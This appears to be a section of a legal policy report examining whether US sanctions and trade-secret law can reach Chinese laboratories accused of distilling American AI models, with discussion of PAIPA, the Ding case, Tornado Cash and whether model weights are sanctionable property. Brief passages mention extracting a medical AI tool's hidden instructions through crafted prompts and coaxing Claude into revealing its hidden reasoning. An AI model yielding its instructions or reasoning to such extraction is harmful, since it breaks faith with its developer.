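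The advantage of a new order is that the president could define the sanctionable conduct. The definition might cover anyone abroad who uses false accounts to collect a model's answers on a large scale and trains a competing model on them. A court would then have to decide only whether the laboratory had done that, not whether it amounted to misappropriation. The drafters would have to set the threshold that Bessent and Kratsios left open, or leave "industrial-scale" undefined and let OFAC decide case by case. A vague definition would give Treasury more flexibility but would worry foreign companies that distil with permission, or that buy training data without knowing where it came from.

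Congress could also supply the definition. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would authorise, but not require, the president to use IEEPA to block companies that the government had identified as extracting American models. Whatever the definition, IEEPA's limits would still apply, and its exemption for informational materials may protect published models.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court struck down Trump's use of IEEPA for tariffs. Six of the nine justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Blocking has a much stronger legal basis, because Congress explicitly authorized the president to "prevent or prohibit" dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court contrasted tariffs with the nine actions that IEEPA lists, which it described as steps a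 president might take in "sanctioning foreign actors" or controlling Americans who trade with them.

The ruling would prevent some milder measures, such as using IEEPA to put a duty of any size on Chinese API services. It could also give opponents an argument against a very broad order, such as a ban on the use of any Chinese model. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a president needs clear permission from Congress for powers of great economic and political importance, even in an emergency. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. Presidents have used IEEPA to block named companies since the 1970s, and an order blocking a few of them should survive even under Roberts's stricter approach.

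### The two lesser lists

Two other government lists of Chinese companies have much weaker effects. Distilling American models, on any scale, is not grounds for putting a company on either list.

Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on OFAC's Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list, but they can otherwise do business with them. To list a company, Treasury must find that it works in China's defence or surveillance technology sector, or that it owns or belongs to a company that does. Treasury listed SenseTime in December 2021, along with the facial-recognition companies Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu. The listing did not prevent SenseTime from obtaining Claude's answers. A listing would matter more to Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, than to a laboratory with no public shares.

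The Pentagon keeps the other list, under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation law for 2021. To list a company, it must find that the company is a Chinese military company operating directly or indirectly in the United States. A company can qualify through ties to the armed forces or by contributing to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion, the state policy of directing civilian technology to military use. From June 2026 the Pentagon may not contract with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through others. The January 2025 list included Tencent, which makes the Hunyuan models. In December 2025 members of Congress asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek.

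Just Security suggests that the military's purchases of Chinese AI could justify new listings on both. Those purchases are weaker evidence when the model is open-weight, because a contractor can build a military system on DeepSeek's published model without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. American officials have said that DeepSeek willingly supported military and intelligence work. If they have evidence of that, it would make a much stronger case than the procurement records.

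### Challenging a designation

A company on the sanctions list can ask OFAC to remove it. The company can argue that OFAC got the facts wrong, or that the company has changed since it was listed, for example by closing the accounts and dismissing the people who ran them. The National Law Review calls this process "narrow, technical, and often difficult".

The company can also sue in federal court, usually in Washington. The judge reviews the administrative record, the file Treasury had when it made its decision, and decides whether the listing was lawful and reasonable on that evidence. There is no trial, so Moonshot's lawyers could not cross-examine Anthropic's engineers. The judge can uphold a listing even if she would not have made it herself. IEEPA also allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone, so Moonshot might have to rebut the accusation without ever learning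 how the government thought Moonshot had obtained Fable's answers.

Two Chinese companies nevertheless won in court in 2021. The Pentagon had put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier list of Chinese military companies, which barred Americans from trading its securities. The Pentagon relied largely on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing that March because this evidence did not show that the Chinese military controlled Xiaomi or was affiliated with it in the sense the law required. In May he also suspended the listing of Luokung, a mapping company, and the government agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

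Those victories are of limited use to an AI developer facing a block. They concerned a Pentagon list created under a 1998 law with a narrow definition, and Congress has since replaced that law with the broader Section 1260H. In 2025 another judge on the same court upheld the Pentagon's listings of the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai under the newer law. OFAC also has far more experience than the Pentagon in building records that hold up in court.

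But Contreras checked whether the evidence matched the legal definition, and a judge could do the same with "misappropriation". Treasury would also be unwise to copy the September advisory into its file unchanged, because the advisory describes DeepSeek distilling models before they were released. The accusation that Kimi K3 came from Fable would be another liability, and Treasury doesn't need it, because the cyber order punishes how a company obtained the data, whatever model it later trained. Treasury could more easily defend a record built on Anthropic's logs of millions of earlier Moonshot queries from accounts under false names.

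## Does distillation count as trade-secret theft under the 2022 intellectual property sanctions law?

Ordinary distillation probably does not count as theft under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA). The law applies only to trade secrets, and a developer that sells its model's answers to the public can hardly call them secret. The State Department has used the law over Chinese AI, sanctioning a start-up and its investors on 19 October 2026 over technology stolen from Google. But the thief in that case copied internal documents, which a laboratory querying a model through an API never sees.

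### Whom the law covers and what it does to them

The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires the president to report to four congressional committees at least once a year, naming every foreign person or company that he determines has "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023, when the act became law. It must also have materially contributed to, or be reasonably likely to result in, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

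Congress did not define "significant". The law firm Foley writes in *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* that the threat test leaves the government substantial discretion, and Foley expects the government to use the law aggressively in fields such as AI. The law's definition of "knowingly" includes people who should have known. If the Claude transcripts that SenseTime bought from data vendors contained trade secrets, the company would find it harder to plead ignorance under PAIPA than under the cyber order.

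The report must also name anyone who provided significant financial, material or technological support for the theft, and any entity that the thief or a supporter owns or controls. It must also name the chief executives and directors of any entity that committed or supported the theft, whether or not they took part.

Once the report names a company, the president must impose at least five of twelve measures. The harshest is blocking. He can also put the company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, stop its foreign-exchange or banking transactions in the United States, or bar its officers from entering the country. But he could satisfy the law with five much milder measures, by denying the company Export-Import Bank support, opposing development loans to it, stopping federal agencies from buying from it, capping its loans from American banks at $10 million a year, and forbidding Americans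 to make large investments in it. Americans could then still pay for its API.

The president has no such choice with individuals. He must block their property and bar them from the country. If he named Alibaba in the report, the law's text would also require him to block the property of its foreign directors. He can waive the sanctions for any person or company if he finds that doing so is in the national interest, but he must give Congress his reasons within 15 days. The law expires in January 2030.

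The State Department decides whom to sanction, and OFAC publishes the entries on its lists and issues any licences. In the first PAIPA action, on 24 February 2026, State sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and a company in the United Arab Emirates that had allegedly helped it evade sanctions, as Foley notes. Treasury was also using the cyber order against the same network, so PAIPA added little in practice. In October, OFAC's entries cited PAIPA alone.

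### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of them were chip blueprints. While still at Google, Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

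In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The judge found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

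The espionage ruling did not get in the way of sanctions, because PAIPA does not require a link to a foreign government. On 19 October the State Department announced them in a statement titled *Imposing Sanctions to Protect Americans from Intellectual Property Theft*. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives its grounds for each of the five targets:

- Shanghai Zhisuan Technology had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets.
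- MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm and start-up incubator, had supported the theft by giving Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.
- Two venture funds that MiraclePlus manages, known as Phase I and Phase II, were linked to it by ownership or control.
- So was Zhiyuan Enterprise, a partnership that Phase I wholly owns.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out that the finding against MiraclePlus does not establish that the firm took anything from Google. Its money also did not pay for the copying, which Ding did while working at Google. State evidently counts funding a company that exploits stolen secrets as support for the theft. On that reading, if State found that a Chinese laboratory had stolen a trade secret, its investors could be at risk of sanctions too.

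Ding is not among the five. PAIPA applies only to foreign persons, and Congress defined a US person to include anyone in the United States, which probably explains why the State Department left his case to the criminal courts.

Ding made many of his uploads in 2022, before PAIPA existed, and State was careful to say that the theft had occurred on or after 5 January 2023. The sanctions still came nearly three years after his last download, although each annual report is supposed to cover the preceding year. State must have read this as a limit on when the president makes his finding, or else treated Zhisuan as still benefiting from the theft. Either approach would let State consider the distillation campaigns of 2024 and 2025.

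### What the October sanctions do

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out five measures against each of the MiraclePlus funds, the fewest that the law allows:

1. Blocking of all property, and a ban on all transactions except the importation of goods.
2. A ban on loans or credits from American financial institutions of more than $10 million in any 12 months.
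3. A ban on foreign-exchange transactions subject to US jurisdiction.
4. A ban on transfers of credit and payments through the banking system, also where the United States has jurisdiction.
5. A ban on Americans buying significant amounts of the entity's shares or debt.

The first measure already prohibits nearly everything the other four do. For example, a bank barred from all dealings with a company cannot lend it $10 million or exchange currency for it. State probably added the other four to reach the required number.

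OFAC put the entities on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which it uses when it picks particular measures for each target. OFAC's entries block the entities' property, but the list's name misleads people. China Money Network, for example, described the measures as non-blocking. An American company that checked its customers only against the better-known SDN List could miss these entities and still face a penalty for dealing with them.

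OFAC softened the sanctions with two general licences. The first carries over permissions from its existing cyber sanctions regulations, such as those for hiring a lawyer. The second gives people until 12:01 a.m. Washington time on 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, its three affiliates and certain companies in which those entities hold a majority stake. MiraclePlus invests in start-ups, so an immediate freeze could have hurt companies with no connection to Ding. The second licence does not cover dealings with Zhisuan.

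China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News. It also said China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Is there a secret in a model's answers?

PAIPA uses the definition of a trade secret in section 1839 of the federal criminal code. Almost any technical or business information can qualify if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it is valuable because other people do not know it and could not readily work it out by proper means.

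The trade-secret law firm Beck Reed Riden writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a model's weights and training methods "comfortably satisfy" this test. If someone copied Claude's weights from Anthropic's servers, PAIPA would apply as well as it fits Ding's case. A distiller gets only the model's answers, and the firm treats that case as harder.

Individual answers fail the first condition because they are on general sale. A company can share a secret with thousands of customers if all of them promise to keep it, but the usual API terms don't require that promise. They bar customers from training a competing model on the answers, but leave them free to put the answers on a website or read them out at a conference.

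The government could argue instead that the secret is the whole collection of answers. Ten million answers might reveal how Claude handles a long coding task, even if no single answer would. The best precedent for this argument is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, from the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Compulife had compiled a database of life insurance premiums and gave free quotes from it on a public website. Its competitors hired a hacker, whose program requested every possible quote for two postal areas, more than 43 million, over four days. In 2020 the court accepted that the individual quotes were not secret, but held that taking enough of them could amount to taking the database. It also held that using a program to collect far more than a person could gather by hand might be improper. In 2024 it upheld a ruling that the competitors had misappropriated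 Compulife's secret.

LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the precedent does not extend to distillation, despite the obvious similarities. Compulife's competitors took information from a proprietary database and allegedly copied software code, and distillation involves neither. Each quote came from data that Compulife already held, so 43 million of them gave the competitors a usable copy of part of its database. A model instead generates its answers on request. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude would not reproduce any file on Anthropic's computers, and the model Alibaba trained on them would have different weights from Claude's. To treat distillation as trade-secret theft, a court would have to accept that an ability, such as being good at debugging, is information that somebody can own and keep secret. Anthropic would struggle to describe the secret it had lost, whereas Compulife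 could point to its database, and any customer can see the model's abilities by using it.

Claude's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret. Showing customers only a summary is a reasonable measure to keep the full version secret, and the full version would be valuable to a competitor. The government would have a credible case if it could prove that a laboratory tricked Claude into revealing this reasoning in bulk. IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices*, which summarises LawAI's analysis, says there is no evidence that distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, or the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Many of the prompts that Anthropic published asked Claude to explain a finished answer. Claude writes that explanation afresh, so it may differ substantially from the original reasoning.

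### Reverse engineering and false names

Even if a model's answers did contain a secret, a laboratory could argue that it had learned the secret lawfully through reverse engineering. Federal trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it, as when a carmaker buys a competitor's engine and takes it apart. Beck Reed Riden calls reverse engineering a "textbook proper means" of acquiring information about a publicly sold product.

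*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, by the lawyer who writes as legallayer, argues that distilling a model is not comparable to a carmaker reverse engineering an engine, because the carmaker owns the engine. An API customer only has permission to use the model's answers under the provider's terms, and every major American provider forbids using them to build a competing model. On this view, a laboratory that knowingly violates that ban loses the protection of reverse engineering, and one that also gets around the provider's controls has used improper means.

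The second half of the argument, about improper means, is much stronger than the first. Congress listed "misrepresentation" as an improper means, alongside theft and bribery, so opening accounts under false names should qualify. The criminal provision under which the jury convicted Ding also covers people who obtain a trade secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception". But LawAI objects that if every breach of terms alone counted as theft, "the concept has no limiting principle".

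False names can show that a laboratory obtained something improperly, but they don't make what it obtained a secret. A company that uses a false name to buy a market report on general sale has deceived the publisher, but it has not learned a trade secret. The same is true of a laboratory that uses a false name to get answers Anthropic would sell to a customer in Canada. Much of the public argument about "stealing" is about the laboratories' methods and doesn't address secrecy. The evidence of improper methods is good, but the government's case on secrecy is weak.

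A few companies have tried to stretch trade-secret law to cover questioning a model. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway used a doctor's credentials to get in, then wrote prompts that made the tool reveal its hidden instructions. RIIPL, an information-law institute at Rutgers University, expected a suit filed that month to test whether extracting data from a generative AI is misappropriation. According to National Law Review, false credentials and impersonation could amount to improper means. OpenEvidence had tried to keep its instructions from every user, an advantage that a distillation case would lack. Even so, LawAI reports that observers found a recent claim based on such "jailbreaking" highly questionable, and that the parties settled before a court ruled on it.

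Lawyers disagree about whether distillation counts as trade-secret theft. Michael Ng told IAM magazine that "technical feasibility alone does not make distillation lawful", and he thinks existing trade-secret law gives developers some protection (Kobre & Kim, *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation*, 2026). Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden told The New York Times in June 2026 that it was not clear whether distillation was illegal (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). LawAI considers distillation, as the American laboratories describe it, "very unlikely" to support a successful trade-secret claim under current law. LawAI's view seems right for answers that any customer could buy, but too pessimistic for hidden reasoning, if somebody actually extracted it.

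In PAIPA, Congress borrowed the criminal code's definition of a trade secret but left "theft" undefined. In 2024, Law360's *US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Could Be Imminent* asked whether the State Department would follow court decisions under the criminal law or develop its own approach. State could interpret "theft" broadly, but it has much less freedom to decide what counts as a trade secret.

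### Copyright, contract and computer fraud

Other areas of law may fit distillation better than trade-secret law does, but violating them would not satisfy PAIPA. They matter mainly for lawsuits, prosecutions and the cyber order.

Copyright law is poorly suited to distillation claims. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that AI-generated material earns protection only through a human author's contribution, and Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* discusses that report in connection with distillation. An answer that Claude writes in response to an automated prompt has no human author. Even if it did, the rights would usually belong to the user, as the IPKat blog notes in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*. Suing would also be awkward for American developers, who defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair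 use. Patents offer little more protection. IPKat observes that Google and others, rather than Anthropic, hold the patents on distillation, and similar behaviour would not prove that a student model used a patented method.

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim, because a laboratory that accepts terms against training a competing model and then trains one has broken them. But only the developer can sue, and it would have to prove who controlled each fake account, then either persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment or find assets outside China. The claim may not cover a company that bought its transcripts from a vendor and never accepted any terms. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which examines copyright, trade secrets and contract, likewise says the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and what limits applied.

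The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, punishes people who access a computer without authorization. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the statute in *Van Buren* helps the laboratories, but *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an older case from the federal appeals court that covers California, helps the government. Power Ventures had been collecting data from Facebook with the consent of Facebook users. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but it switched to new ones and kept collecting. The court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the statute, but that continuing to access the site after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission does.

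A laboratory that opens a new account each time Anthropic closes an old one is doing much the same thing. The government would need to show that the laboratory, rather than an independent reseller, knew about the closures and evaded them. It could then charge individuals or use the same facts to support a listing under the unauthorized-access clause of the cyber order, whether or not Claude's answers were secret. Just Security warns, however, that indictments against people in China would be hard to enforce.

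### How far the Ding case is a precedent

The Ding case shows that the State Department will use PAIPA against private Chinese companies over the theft of AI technology, even when the motive was commercial. It will also target the thief's backers, and it will act years later. Chinese laboratories and their investors therefore have reason to take notice, whether or not distillation turns out to count as trade-secret theft.

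The Ding case offers almost no help in deciding whether distillation counts as trade-secret theft, because the files he took fit the usual meaning of a trade secret. Google had kept them confidential, and Ding owed it a duty as an employee. Prosecutors could also list exactly what he took. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* notes that each theft count corresponded to one of seven categories of secrets. A comparable case against Moonshot would have to identify the secrets in 23 million exchanges with Claude, most of which any paying customer could have had.

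The text of PAIPA does not require a court to find theft before State imposes sanctions, a question Law360 raised in 2024. But in both rounds of sanctions, State had a conviction to rely on. One round followed a jury's verdict, and the February round followed a guilty plea from the man who sold the stolen tools to Operation Zero. No court has convicted anyone at the accused laboratories of stealing trade secrets through distillation, so State would have to make that finding itself.

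A laboratory could then challenge the finding in court. Judges defer less to the executive branch on the meaning of a statute than on threats to national security, particularly since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must interpret the law for themselves. Judges have applied the term "trade secret" for decades, and the State Department would be asking them to extend it to something on public sale.

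Treasury has little reason to take that risk while the cyber order allows the same freeze without requiring a trade secret. Just Security favors sanctions on the laboratories but advises against starting with PAIPA, since it would largely duplicate the other powers on "less settled legal footing". PAIPA would become the better choice if investigators found conduct closer to Ding's, such as a Chinese laboratory paying an Anthropic employee for training code.

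## Can a model itself be sanctioned, or only its developer?

Treasury could block Moonshot, but it probably could not block copies of Kimi K3 that others have already downloaded. IEEPA lets the president freeze property in which a foreign person has "any interest". To block a downloaded copy, Treasury would have to show that the weights are property and that Moonshot still has an interest in them. It would also have to overcome a clause in IEEPA that protects trade in information, and American users could argue that a ban violated their freedom of speech. These obstacles matter much less for Moonshot's API and its contracts with American cloud companies.

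### What a developer keeps after publishing a model

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. In the Kimi K3 licence, it claims copyright in the whole package, including the weights, and lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune or sell it for free if they keep the copyright notice. As with K2, the largest commercial users must also display the model's name. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt from both conditions.

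Cloud companies did not need a separate agreement with Moonshot to host earlier Kimi models. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to take a share of the revenue. According to Willison, seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price. The American data company Databricks offers Kimi models in its own service, on terms that forbid customers to distil them into competing models.

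DeepSeek and Alibaba have kept far fewer rights over their models than Moonshot has. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires users only to keep the copyright and permission notices, and it expressly allowed people to distil the model. Alibaba released its open Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also licenses Alibaba's patents to users but not its trademarks, and which cannot be revoked for users who keep to its terms. Neither company charges for these models. Some older Qwen models came with a condition closer to Moonshot's: a company with more than 100 million monthly users had to ask Alibaba for a licence.

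Moonshot may not have a copyright in K3's weights. Like Claude's answers, the weights have no obvious human author, because a training program set the numbers. Moonshot could argue that its engineers selected the data and designed the training, much as an editor selects the poems in an anthology. But readers can see the editor's selection in an anthology, whereas they can't see the training texts in K3's weights, and copyright doesn't protect a method of production. Moonshot has a better claim to copyright in any code and documentation that its staff wrote for the same download. If it has no copyright in the weights, its conditions bind only people who agreed to them as a contract, which may not include someone who got a copy from a friend.

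OFAC's definition of property includes copyrights, trademarks, royalties and "contracts of any nature whatsoever". A block on Moonshot would therefore freeze its right to a share of a cloud company's revenue, and the cloud company could not renegotiate the deal without a licence from OFAC. It is harder to say whether an American company that merely runs K3 is dealing in Moonshot's property.

### Tornado Cash

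Treasury has already tried to sanction Tornado Cash, software that its developers could no longer control. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Users deposit a fixed sum in a shared pool and receive a secret key. Anyone with the key can later withdraw the same sum to a different address. If enough people use the pool, outsiders cannot tell which deposit a withdrawal came from. North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen cryptocurrency.

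The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when somebody sends them money or a key. The developers could update them at first, but in 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed anyone's ability to change or delete at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools.

On 8 August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash to the SDN List, naming its website, 37 smart contracts and an address for donations. Three months later it replaced this listing with one that named 53 addresses and described Tornado Cash as an organisation. Between the two listings, GitHub, which hosted the source code, took the code down and suspended two contributors' accounts, according to the digital rights group EFF (2023). Professor Matthew Green, an EFF client, had been using the code in his classes.

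That September OFAC said Americans could copy the source code, put it online, discuss it and teach it, provided they did not make a prohibited transaction. GitHub then restored the code, but only for reading, as The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode* reports. EFF complained that OFAC had not said whether programmers could develop the code further or reuse it in another project. OFAC had also qualified its examples with "absent additional facts", without saying what those facts might be.

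Six users sued. The trial judge sided with Treasury, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be "capable of being owned", and that an owner can normally exclude other people. Nobody could exclude anyone from the unchangeable pools, so even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money after the listing.

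Treasury argued that the pools were nevertheless contracts or services, both of which appear in OFAC's definition of property. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it, and that a contract needs a second party. He also rejected the argument that the pools were a service, because they involved no human effort and were more like a tool used to perform one. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could list, or whether it had an interest in the pools.

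Treasury, under Secretary Bessent, removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), and said the removal was discretionary. Its lawyers told the trial court in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) that the case was now moot. The judge disagreed and in April permanently barred Treasury from enforcing the listing. Roman Semenov, one of the founders, stayed on the list after the software was removed, as Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Whirlwind of Change*.

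### Whose property is a downloaded model?

Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash pools in the way that mattered most to the court, because Moonshot cannot change, delete or switch off a copy of K3 on somebody else's server, and listing Moonshot would not stop that copy from running. Willett's view of services also helps users, because the weights do nothing until somebody sends them a prompt, and then the user's computers run the model.

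But unlike the pools, which nobody could own, each server that holds K3 has an owner. An American company can delete its copy or block access to it. Treasury would therefore find it easier than in *Van Loon* to show that the copy is property, but would still have to show that Moonshot has an interest in it. It could cite Willett, who contrasted the pools with copyrights, noting that copyrights can be owned and that Tornado Cash did not profit from the unchangeable pools. Moonshot claims a copyright and is trying to profit from companies that host K3. OFAC also defines an interest broadly, as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect".

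A user's best argument is that owning a copy of K3 is different from owning its copyright. If Treasury blocked a Chinese novelist, her American readers would not have to freeze their books. Unlike reading a book, running K3 requires copying the weights into a computer's memory, which needs Moonshot's permission if Moonshot holds a copyright. But Moonshot gave that permission before any block, asked for nothing in return, and has nothing further to do.

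The user has a stronger case than Treasury when a model is under the MIT or Apache licence, or when K3 is used internally. Treasury's case is stronger against a cloud company that needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell K3, because that agreement is a contract with a blocked party, whatever the legal status of the weights. Interconnected argues that Moonshot's choice to earn revenue from K3 also makes K3 easier to regulate.

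Treasury also has more power over new downloads from Moonshot's own page on Hugging Face, because Moonshot can replace or remove the files there. *Van Loon* concerned only software that nobody could change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade a smart contract may bring it back under OFAC's authority. According to OFAC's *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022), the cyber order also forbids Americans to receive goods or services from a blocked person, even without paying. Treasury could argue that an American who downloaded K3 from Moonshot's page after Treasury blocked the company had received a good or service from a blocked person. The argument would not cover an American who got the same file from a university in Canada.

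*Van Loon* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so another court could decide that property includes things nobody controls. Treasury's September 2022 guidance also gives users little protection, because it dealt with reading and teaching code. Some researchers study model weights, but most people download them to run them.

### The exemption for information

Even if the weights are Moonshot's property, Congress has limited what the president can do about them. He may not use IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The U.S. Code lists examples including publications, films, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, and the exemption applies whether or not the exchange is commercial. Congress first enacted the exemption in 1988. In 1994 it added the word "information" and the phrase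 "regardless of format or medium of transmission", according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*.

OFAC's cyber regulations don't mention the exemption, though they list others for personal communications, American intelligence work and NASA's activities. But OFAC cannot use a power that Congress withheld from the president, and Obama's cyber order applies "except to the extent provided by statutes". TURBOFAC, a research service for sanctions lawyers, concludes from OFAC's guidance that IEEPA's exemptions apply to the cyber sanctions, apart from the one for humanitarian donations, which Obama expressly set aside.

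Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that downloading an open model could be an exempt transfer of information, according to Interconnected. The text of the exemption supports him, because weights are a file of numbers and Congress protected information in any format, including the CD-ROMs on which people bought software in 1994. TURBOFAC notes that in another sanctions programme, OFAC excludes certain export-controlled software from the exemption if it is "not publicly available", which suggests that other software can qualify. That exclusion also applies only to American exports, and an American who downloads K3 is importing it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog compares the exemption to the rule that leaves published software outside export controls, and traces both to First Amendment values.

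The government's best reply is the much narrower definition in a 2025 Justice Department rule on sales of Americans' personal data to China and other countries. The rule, also issued under IEEPA, limits informational materials to "expressive material" and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Information or informational materials*). K3's weights are technical and functional. The rule does not govern Treasury's sanctions, and courts need not defer to it, but it has some support in the congressional report on the 1994 amendment, which said the exemption was meant for information "protected under the First Amendment" (quoted in *Marland v. Trump*). A court that decided weights were not speech could rely on that line to exclude them from the exemption.

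*Marland* was one of two cases in which TikTok's defenders used the exemption in 2020. In August, President Trump invoked IEEPA against the Chinese-owned video app. The Commerce Department then ordered American companies to stop distributing it through app stores and, later, to stop hosting its data. In *Tiktok Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols suspended the app-store ban in September and the remaining measures in December. In *Marland*, three people who made videos for the app persuaded Judge Wendy Beetlestone to suspend the later measures at the end of October.

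The government told both judges that it was regulating business deals between companies, not the videos. Both replied that Congress had forbidden indirect regulation too, and that a ban on distributing and hosting TikTok would stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad. *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) takes its title from Beetlestone's view that the exemption creates an area where the president's emergency powers do not apply. No appeals court ruled on the question because President Biden revoked Trump's order in June 2021 and the government dropped its appeals.

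These rulings only partly help someone who wants to download K3. The judges protected videos that people had made for other people, and did not have to decide whether TikTok's software was itself informational material. A model's weights are more like the app than the videos. Still, the rulings make it hard for Treasury to argue that it can ban the use of a model while leaving the download legal, because such a ban could indirectly restrict imports, just as a ban on reading foreign books would.

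### A download, an API and a custom model

OFAC applies the exemption only to material "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, a condition in its Iran regulations (reproduced on FindLaw). An American distributor can buy a finished Iranian film but cannot pay the director to make a new one. OFAC also excludes substantive alterations and marketing or consulting services from the exemption. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted this distinction and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed planning software to Iranian companies and tailored it to their needs. The court deferred to OFAC's interpretation, as courts did at the time, so a judge today might reconsider the question.

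Under OFAC's distinction, the exemption protects free downloads the most. Moonshot finished K3's weights before publishing them, and every user gets the same file. If weights count as information, Treasury cannot use IEEPA to stop an American from downloading them, even from Moonshot's own page after Treasury has blocked the company.

When a customer uses Moonshot's API, K3 generates the answer on Moonshot's servers after the customer asks the question. Moonshot could argue that this resembles a news wire feed, which Congress protected and whose subscribers also pay for reports that nobody has written yet. But a wire agency sends the same report to all its subscribers, while K3 generates each answer for one customer. Treasury would probably win that argument, and could then forbid payments for the API.

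Treasury would have an easier case against a customised model. Suppose an American insurer paid Moonshot to fine-tune K3 on its old claims files. The tuned weights would not exist when the parties signed, and Moonshot would be altering its model for a customer, which OFAC expressly excludes from the exemption. If the insurer downloaded K3 and did the tuning itself, it would import only the finished original and receive no service from Moonshot.

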